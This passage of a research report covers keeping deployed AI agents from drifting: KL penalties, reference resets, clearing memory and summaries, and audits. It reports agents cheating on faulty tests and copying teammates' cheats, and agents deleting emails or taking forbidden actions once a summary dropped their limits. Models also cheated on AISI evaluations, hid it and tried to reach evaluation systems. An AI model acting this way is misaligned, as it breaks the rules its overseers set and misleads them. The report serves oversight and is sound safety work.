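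In paired comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated Mixtral's own teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases and the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of roughly 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing while a student apologises for being a bother. The agent had therefore probably moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral, which imitates them.

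When the researchers lengthened the conversations without increasing the budget, the average divergence per token fell. But empty lines were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. An operator who watches only the average per token could therefore miss a lasting change that the agent used its budget to make at the start, and should watch total divergence too.

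The experiment shows a trained agent using a modest budget to turn a rare, simple behaviour into its normal one. However, the evidence comes from only six usable training runs, and a rude teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe. The experiment also didn't test whether the highest-scoring plans are generally simple, which the theorem relies on.

### Asking for help when uncertain

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability any of those models gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

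Suppose two models fit the analysts' record, one predicting that they flag a doubtful identification 99% of the time and the other 90%. The cautious imitator flags such an identification 90% of the time, leaves it unflagged 1% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 9%. If a third plausible model predicts that the analysts never leave one unflagged, the 1% becomes zero, and no agent with a finite divergence from the imitator can leave one unflagged.

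As long as the set includes a correct model of the analysts, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. An agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the analysts, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. Requests for help become rarer over time because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum, even over an endless deployment.

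The proposal is still theoretical, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. The method would also prevent some useful but unfamiliar behaviour, and people would have to be available to answer the agent's questions.

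### Rewards with extreme errors

Faulty scoring can defeat the penalty even when the reference policy is sound. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value rises, so extreme values are rare, but less rare than in an exponential distribution.

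They proved that if the rewards earned by the reference policy are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. To see why, choose a very high score t and let p(t) be the reference's chance of exceeding it. Now raise that chance to c/t, where c is the desired increase in average reward. Since c/t × t = c, the average rises by at least about c. The divergence is at most roughly

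(c/t) × log[1/p(t)]

With a heavy tail, log[1/p(t)] grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises. The table applies this to an increase of at least 10, using a power law, p(t) = 1/t³, for the heavy tail and an exponential, p(t) = exp(−t), for the light tail.

| Score to exceed | New chance of exceeding it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
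| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference except in about one case in 100,000, where it produces a greatly overrated response. With a heavy tail, even a β of 1,000 would subtract only 0.3 from a gain of at least 10. The formula for the best policy also fails, because Z(x), which should make the probabilities add up to 1, is infinite.

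If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed but the true value is not, the reward can rise without limit while the responses become no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With light tails, a limit on divergence also limits the average reward. If the errors are also unrelated to the true value, and that value has no upper limit, weakening the divergence penalty can improve the responses indefinitely.

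The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with a small reward model, built on Pythia 1.4B, and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, which also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. A search for text that Starling would overrate found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best result in 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence from the reference policy by more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

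Light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues couldn't search every possible text. They also think that errors and true quality are related in practice, because earlier experiments by Gao and others found that responses got worse under heavy optimisation. Other policies also score well, so training may never find the ones in the proof.

An armed force can avoid this failure by using a score with upper and lower limits, such as pass or fail. That creates a different risk if the true stakes have no such limits. If the score penalizes a planning agent no more for a lost convoy than for a late one, the agent has no incentive to take extra care to avoid the loss.

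### Training without the penalty

Some developers now train without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two openly available models, removed it, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept one. The penalty slows training, and if a program can check the answers reliably, there may be few inflated scores to prevent.

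Their experiments suggest that the choice depends on what scores the answers. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, with either a program or another language model judging the answers. They also tried gradient regularisation, which steers training away from solutions where a tiny change in the weights would change the reward sharply. The idea is that solutions that fool a judge tend to be this sensitive. The table shows the share of test problems each model solved.

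| Model size and judge | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion weights, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion weights, language model | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion weights, language model | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and hardly affected the larger one's when a program scored the answers. When a language model scored them, removing the penalty ruined the larger model. Models trained this way without the penalty learned to add brackets and formatting tags that got high scores for wrong answers. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty's strength for these tests, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap between it and gradient regularisation.

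Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward instead. They train the reward model to give low scores to responses that a policy would choose to exploit it, while still matching people's recorded preferences. When summarising posts, they sampled several summaries and kept the highest-scoring one. The chosen summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic reward model and 32.0% with an ordinary one. A model trained on the pessimistic reward without any penalty moved far from the original data but still wrote good summaries, which suggests that a large divergence isn't always a problem.

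Both methods can replace the penalty as a defence against inflated scores, but neither adds an incentive to preserve habits that the score leaves out, such as flagging doubtful identifications. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty usually made little difference to other abilities. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't cover a case where the score rewards dropping the habit.

### Resetting the reference

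A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current model. It is the opposite of a rollback, because the reference changes to match the model. Developers can then keep penalizing divergence from the reference without holding the model near its starting point forever.

The technique is best known from ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning that NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2025. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from the same group, also describes it. The group trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. They kept a very small penalty (β = 0.0001) because it stabilised training and stopped the model from settling too early on a narrow range of answers. As the model moved away from the reference, however, the penalty began to dominate, and the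 updates shrank.

When test scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers therefore replaced the reference with a more recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's record of past updates. Near the end of the first run, for example, the score on a programming test dropped sharply. After a reset, training resumed with the same settings and the scores improved again. Over eight runs, average results rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

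Even with resets, Liu and colleagues still had to watch for bad habits. During the third run, the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so they changed the scoring to penalise this. They also sometimes reset the reference after a sudden rise in divergence. A reset brings the measured divergence back to nearly zero, even though the model has not moved any closer to its original behaviour.

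### Coverage collapse

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain why a fixed reference can slow learning so badly. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of attempts it needs to produce a response with the highest reward. If the chance of producing one is 1 in 6, the model needs six attempts on average.

Huang and colleagues constructed a case with a single question and a starting model that needs at most six attempts to find the best response. They analysed training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that many later ones build on. The average reward rises steadily because other good responses become more common, but the best response becomes exponentially rare. The model can only learn from responses it produces, so it gets almost no signal that would lead it to the best one. Reaching a nearly optimal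 policy can then take exponentially many steps. They call this coverage collapse. It happens even when training computes each update exactly, and in this case no strength of KL penalty to the starting model prevents it.

The penalty fails because it must be weak enough to let the model move to a much better policy, but a penalty that weak pulls the model back strongly only after the best response has become very rare.

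With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty and make a small, manageable improvement. Huang and colleagues proved that if every stage gets close enough to its own best policy, the gap between the final average reward and the highest possible one is at most

β × log(2C) / T

where C is the starting model's average number of attempts and T is the number of stages. With C = 6 and β = 1, 25 stages bring the gap below 0.1. For most questions, every model along the way also produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model did.

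Huang and colleagues' complete guarantees, including the one on the number of training steps, apply to simplified models that adjust weights on top of fixed features and answer in one go. They note that training for DeepSeek and Kimi models also resets the reference, so the theory addresses a common practice. "Best" here means best according to the reward, so if only a forbidden shortcut earns the full reward, resets help the model reach it.

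### When resets improve the true reward

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets improve what developers want as well as the score used in training. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a smaller one, trained on the large one's preferences, supplied the imperfect score for training. They reset the reference policy every 200 steps, then used the large reward model to measure how often each model's summaries beat the reference summaries.

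| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped considerably in three of the four cases. The results were weaker on AlpacaFarm, a broader set of instructions for which another language model judged the answers. Resets raised the smallest model's win rate from 16.9% to 17.4%, but lowered the middle model's from 27.6% to 27.1% and the largest's from 52.8% to 49.2%.

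Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains on summaries to the long stretches of training between resets. Once the reward levels off, continued training moves the model to a flatter region where the imperfect reward model is more accurate, and the next stage starts there. Neither a weaker fixed penalty nor one reduced in steps produced the same gains.

### How a small shortcut grows

Resets have a cost that appears when each stage reaches the best policy for its own reference. Apart from the factor Z(x), the first stage multiplies the original probability of a response by exp(r/β), and the second stage multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After k stages,

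π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(k × r(x,y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the same policy that a single run would produce with a penalty of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both derive this result.

In the earlier example, leaving a doubtful identification unflagged earned a reward of 1. A single run with β at 1 raised the frequency of this shortcut from 1% to only 2.7%. The table shows what happens if the force resets the reference after every stage and never changes the scoring.

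| Stages completed | How often the agent takes the shortcut | Divergence from the latest reference | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 16.9% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

Each stage looks like a small change on its own. The KL divergence from the latest reference never exceeds about 0.12, and by the tenth stage it is close to zero because the agent has almost no room left to change. The divergences for the first five stages sum to only 0.31, but by then the divergence from the original reference is already 2.09. A series of small steps can therefore move the agent much further from the original than the sum of their KL divergences suggests.

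An armed force could reset its reference by accident. Training software usually uses the model at the start of a run as the reference, so a force that starts each week's run from last week's agent resets the reference every week. If it kept the vetted checkpoint as the reference, the best policy would take the shortcut 2.7% of the time, no matter how many weeks training continued.

Real training may not reach the best policy at each stage, so use of the shortcut could grow more slowly. The force could also notice it and change the scoring, but resets also slow the repair. Suppose the force discovers that the agent takes the shortcut 60% of the time and gives the shortcut a reward of −1. If it keeps resetting the reference with β at 1, returning to 1% takes five stages. If it makes the vetted checkpoint the reference again, the best policy takes the shortcut 0.4% of the time after one stage,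 though that reference would also pull the agent away from useful things it has learned.

The same multiplication makes resets valuable. Suppose a useful technique appears once in a million cases and earns a reward of 1. With β at 1 and a fixed reference, its frequency would never rise above about three in a million. With resets, the agent would use it more than half the time after 14 stages. A force that expects its agents to learn for years may need resets, but the reference then no longer represents the conduct the force originally approved. The force could limit the damage by allowing a reset only after the current model passes the full set of behavioural tests, so that each new reference is also a vetted checkpoint.

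### A frozen reference for measurement

An operator can also let the training reference move and keep a frozen copy of the original vetted checkpoint only for measurement. At regular intervals, the operator estimates the current model's divergence from the frozen copy on a fixed set of situations. In the shortcut example, this estimate rises from 0.01 to 4.56, while the estimated divergence from the latest reference stays low.

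Ackermann and colleagues did something close to this. They plotted the true reward against divergence from the initial model for runs with resets and runs with a fixed reference. They were comparing the reward each method gained, so the experiment doesn't settle whether an operator could use the divergence as a warning of worsening conduct. Encouragingly, Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence from the starting model tracked the loss of older abilities, although Chen and colleagues found a weaker link.

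An average can hide changes in rare cases, so the operator would need to measure divergence separately for doubtful identifications. The operator should also measure it in both directions to catch a dropped precaution. Someone would still need to examine what the agent now does differently before allowing the next reset.

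## Clearing context and memory

Clearing an agent's context and memory removes the text it works from, which rollbacks and KL penalties can't change. Clearing is quick and needs no training, but the same text also contains useful lessons and instructions people gave the agent as it worked.

### Four grades of clearing

Suppose one of the armed force's agents has stopped flagging doubtful identifications after three months of work. Its operator can start a new session, replace the current session's history with a summary, or delete selected memories or all of them.

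| What the operator does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a new session | The conversation so far, including any corrections in it | Persistent memory, files, saved tools and other agents' records |
| Summarises the history | Whatever the summary leaves out | The summary, and everything that survives a new session |
| Deletes chosen memories | Those entries | Other entries, including any the agent based on the deleted ones |
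| Deletes all memories | The whole store | Files, saved tools, the workflow, other agents' records and the current context |

If the agent has already retrieved a bad memory, its context contains a copy, so deleting the original changes nothing until the operator also starts a new session.

Agents also rewrite their own memories. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe systems in which the agent decides when to add, update, delete or retrieve an entry, and warn that repeated summarising can gradually distort facts. Suppose the agent reads a note that unflagged reports go through faster and uses it to write a general rule for handling urgent reports. Deleting the note leaves the rule in place, much as deleting a ChatGPT chat leaves the memories saved from it. To remove a bad lesson completely, the operator needs a record of what the agent wrote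 after reading the note.

Some designs delete old memories automatically. Lam and colleagues propose scoring each memory with a formula from earlier research:

relevance = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory, η sets how quickly relevance fades, and κ sets the shape of the decline. The system archives or deletes a memory once its score falls below a threshold. With η at 30 days, κ at 1 and a threshold of 0.1, a memory lasts 69 days after its last retrieval. A note about a road that floods every spring would disappear by late summer. A harmful shortcut that the agent retrieves every day would never score below about 0.97, so automatic forgetting can't remove a habit in regular use.

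### How memories changed agents' conduct

Besides their self-training experiments, Shao and colleagues ran tests in which an agent's memory changed but its weights did not. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, worked through a set of software problems three times and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context.

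They also wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent a record of past actions and feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. The researchers tested seven leading models on these cases.

| Measure | Without memory | With memory | With memory, told to treat it as reference |
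|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe answers in the 40 cases, average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The coding result is good evidence that clearing can work. The weights were the same in both conditions, so deleting the strategies and starting a new session should return the refusal rate to about 99%. The 40 cases probably exaggerate the everyday danger, because the researchers wrote the records to favour an action that would be wrong in the new situation. But they show that the unsafe answers came from the memories, since no model gave an unsafe answer without them.

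The last column shows the effect of a milder remedy, telling agents that memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently. This recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost from the refusal rate, or 28%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a later report from the same laboratory, likewise concluded that safety reminders offer only superficial protection against such changes. An operator could use the instruction as a stopgap while looking for the bad entries.

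A single event can be enough to create a harmful habit. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Ten requests is a small test, but the sudden change differs from the gradual decline that the same researchers saw when models trained themselves.

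A sudden collapse makes the cause easier to find, because the operator has to search only the last few rounds of the log. But deleting the record of that one refund may not be enough, because by round 100 the agent could have granted many more refunds and recorded good ratings for them. Restoring the memory as it stood at round 50 would remove all those records, and the operator could then add back later entries unrelated to refunds.

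### Harmless memories in the wrong place

Finding the entries to delete is harder when none of them looks wrong. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories of a user's private life affect unrelated professional work. Its benchmark, MEMDRIFT, has 105 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose a validation setting before merging a large product catalogue. The proper setting is "comprehensive", but the memory can make the agent more likely to choose "quick".

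The researchers recorded the settings that each model chose without any memories, then measured what share of the critical settings changed for the worse when they added five or six memories. Across eight models, the share was 5–12% with neutral memories and 38–83% with memories that expressed a trait such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. Three widely used memory systems produced the same problem, often by storing a preference about novels or holidays as a general rule.

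MEMDRIFT is a worst-case test. A language model revised each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so the results don't show how often drift occurs in ordinary use. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, as when a memory and a setting both contained the word "quick". When the researchers replaced the memories with ones that expressed the same trait in different words, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. An armed force could see a mild version of the problem if an agent skipped a check because of a note that a commander likes short briefings.

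Dabas and colleagues tried two defences. A warning to ignore irrelevant memories cut the share of worsened settings for GPT-5.4 from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A filter based on a small language model did better, withholding every harmful memory in MEMDRIFT, where private and professional topics are easy to tell apart.

The filter did much worse on 50 cases in which the connection was less obvious. For example, a note that a user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer matters for meal planning because it implies that the user is vegetarian. In these cases, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. A filter that withholds a useful memory from one task can still supply it for the next, but an operator who deleted memories on the same judgement would permanently lose 39% of the relevant ones.

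### Whether a long session keeps getting worse

Starting a new session helps most if agents steadily deteriorate as a session goes on. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that they do. In its simulation of teams of agents, a stability score falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points per 50 after 300 interactions. The simulation includes a reset that clears an agent's accumulated context and restarts it from its original instructions. Sending work to stable agents and resetting the others reduced simulated drift by 63%. These figures all depend on Rath's assumptions about how agents behave, so they are not evidence that a reset works in practice.

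In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured drift in real models and found that it levelled off. Three openly available models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. At every turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and conversation history. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities stayed within a fairly narrow band.

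Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6–12%. Another model rated how well the customers' replies fitted their goals and characters, and its average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

In another task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while a user pressed for a chattier style. To estimate where the divergence would settle, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line:

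change by the next turn = a + b × current divergence

The change is zero when the divergence equals −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. The divergence tended to fall when it was above that level and rise when it was below. With reminders, the estimated level fell to 17.6 for this model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

These estimates are rough because the conversations lasted only eight turns. With reminders, b for the smaller model was −2.44. Taken literally, that value means a divergence 1 point above the level would next land 1.44 points below it, then about 2.1 points above it, with ever wider swings. The measurements are more convincing than the fitted line, but they come from short conversations with small or older models. They also show only that the models did not diverge further from GPT-4.1, which is an imperfect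 standard of good conduct.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed one small model, Qwen3-8B, for much longer. The model processed 400 simple records one after another, and Serval scored each part of the task separately. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never lost count of the records. But its error rate in recognising records it had already seen rose from about 0.2% per step to 1.1% after step 200, partly because some later repeats referred to records much further back.

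Serval also added 10 to one count in the model's own history, and the model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count came before each later message, the model recovered within two steps every time. But reminders can also do harm. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model began making recognition errors within 25 steps in all eight runs.

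Length alone is therefore a weak reason to clear a session. A better reason is that the agent keeps copying a mistake from its own history, although a short, exact correction may work just as well. If the agents have left several identifications unflagged that day, their supervisor could try restating just the flagging rule before clearing the session.

### Rules lost in a summary

Summarising can cause drift by removing the rules that kept the agent's behaviour in check, even though it seems the mildest form of clearing because the agent can carry on with its work.

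*KVMem* (2026) argues that no summary can be completely safe, because whoever writes it has to choose what to keep before knowing what will matter later, and two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose a supervisor told one agent never to rely on photographs more than a week old, and gave another no such rule. If both summaries read "sort the remaining reports", the first agent can no longer tell that it has an extra rule.

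In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its history was long enough to need a summary. After the summary, a scripted user told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

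Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full history was in view. After the history was summarized, the models broke the rules in 30% of cases. In five models examined more closely, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not.

Summarising increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing private data, rose by only 6 points. Models learn general norms in training and may follow them without a reminder, whereas a company's spending limit exists only in the text. An order to flag doubtful identifications is probably more like the spending limit than a general norm.

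Chen also found that the model writing the summary mattered more than the agent reading it. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases after reading a summary by the same model and in 53% after reading one by DeepSeek. An operator who switches to a cheaper summariser could therefore make an agent less safe without changing the agent.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied longer tasks with many summaries. In one, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules that barred them from copying it, using the internet or basing their version on the original code. The first summary left out about one of these rules on average, and the tenth about two. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule didn't come back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some agents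 cheated, but the lost rules don't explain why, because the cheating began before the first summary.

The same researchers examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries kept 81% of them, far more than the 17% average in Wang and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues usually placed a single instruction at the start of a long history, much of it unrelated work. Many of the real instructions described what to build, and summaries lost only 6% of those, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. By the same pattern, a summary would probably keep an order to sort today's reports but be more likely to drop an order to flag the doubtful ones.

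A missing rule does damage only if the agent is able to break it. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in 1,800 simulated runs of tasks such as sorting email and releasing software. They sometimes replaced the history with a summary that deliberately left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. In the main experiment, agents given these summaries took a forbidden action in 55% of runs when their tools made one possible, and never broke a limit when no such action was available. In a further test, agents broke the limits in 87% of runs when the summary left them out and in none when it kept them.

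Operators can therefore protect a rule by removing the means of breaking it, for example with software that holds back any report lacking a completed identification check. They can also keep the rule out of the text that gets summarised. In Chen's tests, summarising didn't increase violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the software preserves. Adding the rules back after each summary also reduced violations to 0%, and the rules took up only about 47 tokens.

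Wang and colleagues used a separate program to collect a user's instructions and attach them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Starting a new session also protects standing orders, because the agent begins again from the complete originals, but it doesn't restore anything a supervisor said only in conversation.

### Returning a cleared agent to its group

Clearing one agent's context and memory may achieve little if the agent then returns to work with others that have the same habit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. In the basic task, agents wrote code that had to pass several tests, one of them faulty. They could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing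 code to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each team had a file listing the code every member had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. They also continued cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

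Clearing an agent removes its memory of cheating, which puts it in much the same position as one that has never cheated, but the examples it learned from remain in the shared file. If it reads accepted cheats there, it will probably cheat again. The same could happen if the armed force cleared one agent and let it read a shared log in which its colleagues' unflagged reports had gone through without rework. A lone replacement who joins a settled squad faces similar pressure.

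Labelling the bad examples isn't enough either, because Vaid found that rejecting a teammate's cheat gave little protection. The operator should therefore remove the bad entries from the working log and keep a copy for investigators. Clearing all the affected agents before any of them returns to work also makes sense, since an agent that still has the habit can add new examples to a clean file.

Even clearing the whole group may not be enough. In the first round, when the shared files were still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced most of the difference between these agents and those working alone to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. An operator who wiped every memory and shared file but left that sentence could expect the cheating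 to return almost at once. For the armed force, the equivalent might be a standing instruction with praise for reports that pass without rework.

### What clearing costs

Tablan and colleagues' banking tasks give the best measure of how much performance agents lose when their memory is fully deleted. Memory multiplied the agents' successes by 1.6 or 2.6, so deleting it would have eliminated about 38% or 62% of those successes. The loss should be smaller where tasks rarely repeat, because old solutions are less useful there.

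Summarising can do very little harm to performance. Salle and colleagues varied how early it began on long research and programming tasks. The performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can work with about a million tokens at once, hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex has a smaller context, and its score for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when summarising began at 160,000 tokens instead of 260,000 or more. The choice of summariser also mattered, as GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when a smaller model wrote the summaries.

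These agents could recover much of what a summary left out by rereading the files they had saved. An agent that can't do this may lose far more. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which an agent built on GPT-5 that relied on summaries scored 70.5 on a web research test but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of a long text. Before clearing a session, an operator should therefore ask the agent to save its unfinished work to a file, then have someone check that file for the habit the operator is trying to remove.

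Clearing context can even improve performance. Anthropic reported that removing the results of old tool calls, such as pages an agent had already read, raised the agent's score on an internal search test by 29%. Clearing these stale results probably loses the least useful information, but it won't correct a habit that comes from the agent's instructions or notes.

An operator can measure the effect of clearing memory in a particular deployment by running two copies of the agent on the same tasks, one with its memory and one without. Because both copies have the same weights, a consistent difference in skill or conduct must come from the memory. If only the copy without memory flags doubtful identifications, the operator can restore its memories in batches to find out which ones make it stop. Several memories may cause the change only in combination, so the operator should test the final selection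 as a whole.

Clearing can also delete corrections from supervisors. Suppose a supervisor noticed in the second month that an agent was relying on old photographs and told it to stop. Starting a new session removes that correction if it exists only in the conversation, and deleting the whole memory store removes it if the agent saved it there. The agent may then repeat the mistake, and the supervisor may no longer be watching for it.

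The force can avoid this by keeping a separate list of corrections, with the date and reason for each, and loading it into the system message of every new session. A person should maintain the list, because an agent that has drifted might leave out the corrections it no longer follows. Supervisors also make mistakes, and some corrections go out of date. If a supervisor once told the agents to flag fewer reports, loading that instruction into every new session would bring back the habit of flagging too few.

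## Periodic audits on held-out behavioural tests

Rollbacks, penalties and clearing change how an agent behaves, but they don't show whether the change worked. An audit tests the agent's behaviour at regular intervals and compares the results with those of the vetted checkpoint. It can miss drift or report drift that isn't there.

### One audit cycle

Suppose the armed force audits its report-sorting agents every month. To set a baseline, it first runs the vetted checkpoint, with its approved memory, tools and instructions, through several hundred simulated reports and records how often the agent flags doubtful identifications. Each month it gives the current agent the same kind of reports and compares its flagging rate with the baseline.

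The people who write the tests keep them secret from the people who train the agents. An agent that learns on the job could save a note about one test and read it during the next, so the force audits a copy of the agent, deletes the copy and its notes afterwards, and keeps the test logs out of the retraining data.

The copy needs the working agent's memory, tools and instructions as well as its weights, because a test of the model alone can't show how systems built on it differ. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., 2026) gives the example of two medical systems built on one model. The first answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the second must ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.

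An operator also can't assume that a safeguard in the software will work equally well after a change of model. When Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same instruction to help users check their answers, one model's score for doing so rose to the top of the scale and another's didn't change.

Smaller differences in set-up also affect results. After OpenAI revised some of the test results it had published for its GPT-6 Astra model, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, surrounding software and test run. The force should record all three, or it may mistake the effect of a software update for drift.

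An audit should also score what the agent did with each report, regardless of what the agent later says it did. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated. When asked, they admitted cheating less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because some models wrote very little about the step in question. Screening of returning soldiers has a similar weakness, since it relies on their candour.

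In one AISI test, a set-up error made the task impossible, and a model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems over the internet. An audit of planning agents therefore needs to run in an environment from which no order can reach a real convoy.

Finally, the force writes down how it will respond to each possible result before it sees any results. A written rule makes it harder for a commander who likes the faster reports to explain away a failure. The rule should also cover problems that staff notice but no test measures. For example, OpenAI's launch tests for a GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, and OpenAI later withdrew the update.

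### Why "no significant change" is not enough

A common rule is to approve the current model if its score doesn't differ significantly from the baseline. This rewards small audits. With only ten test cases, chance could explain almost any difference, so nearly every model would pass.

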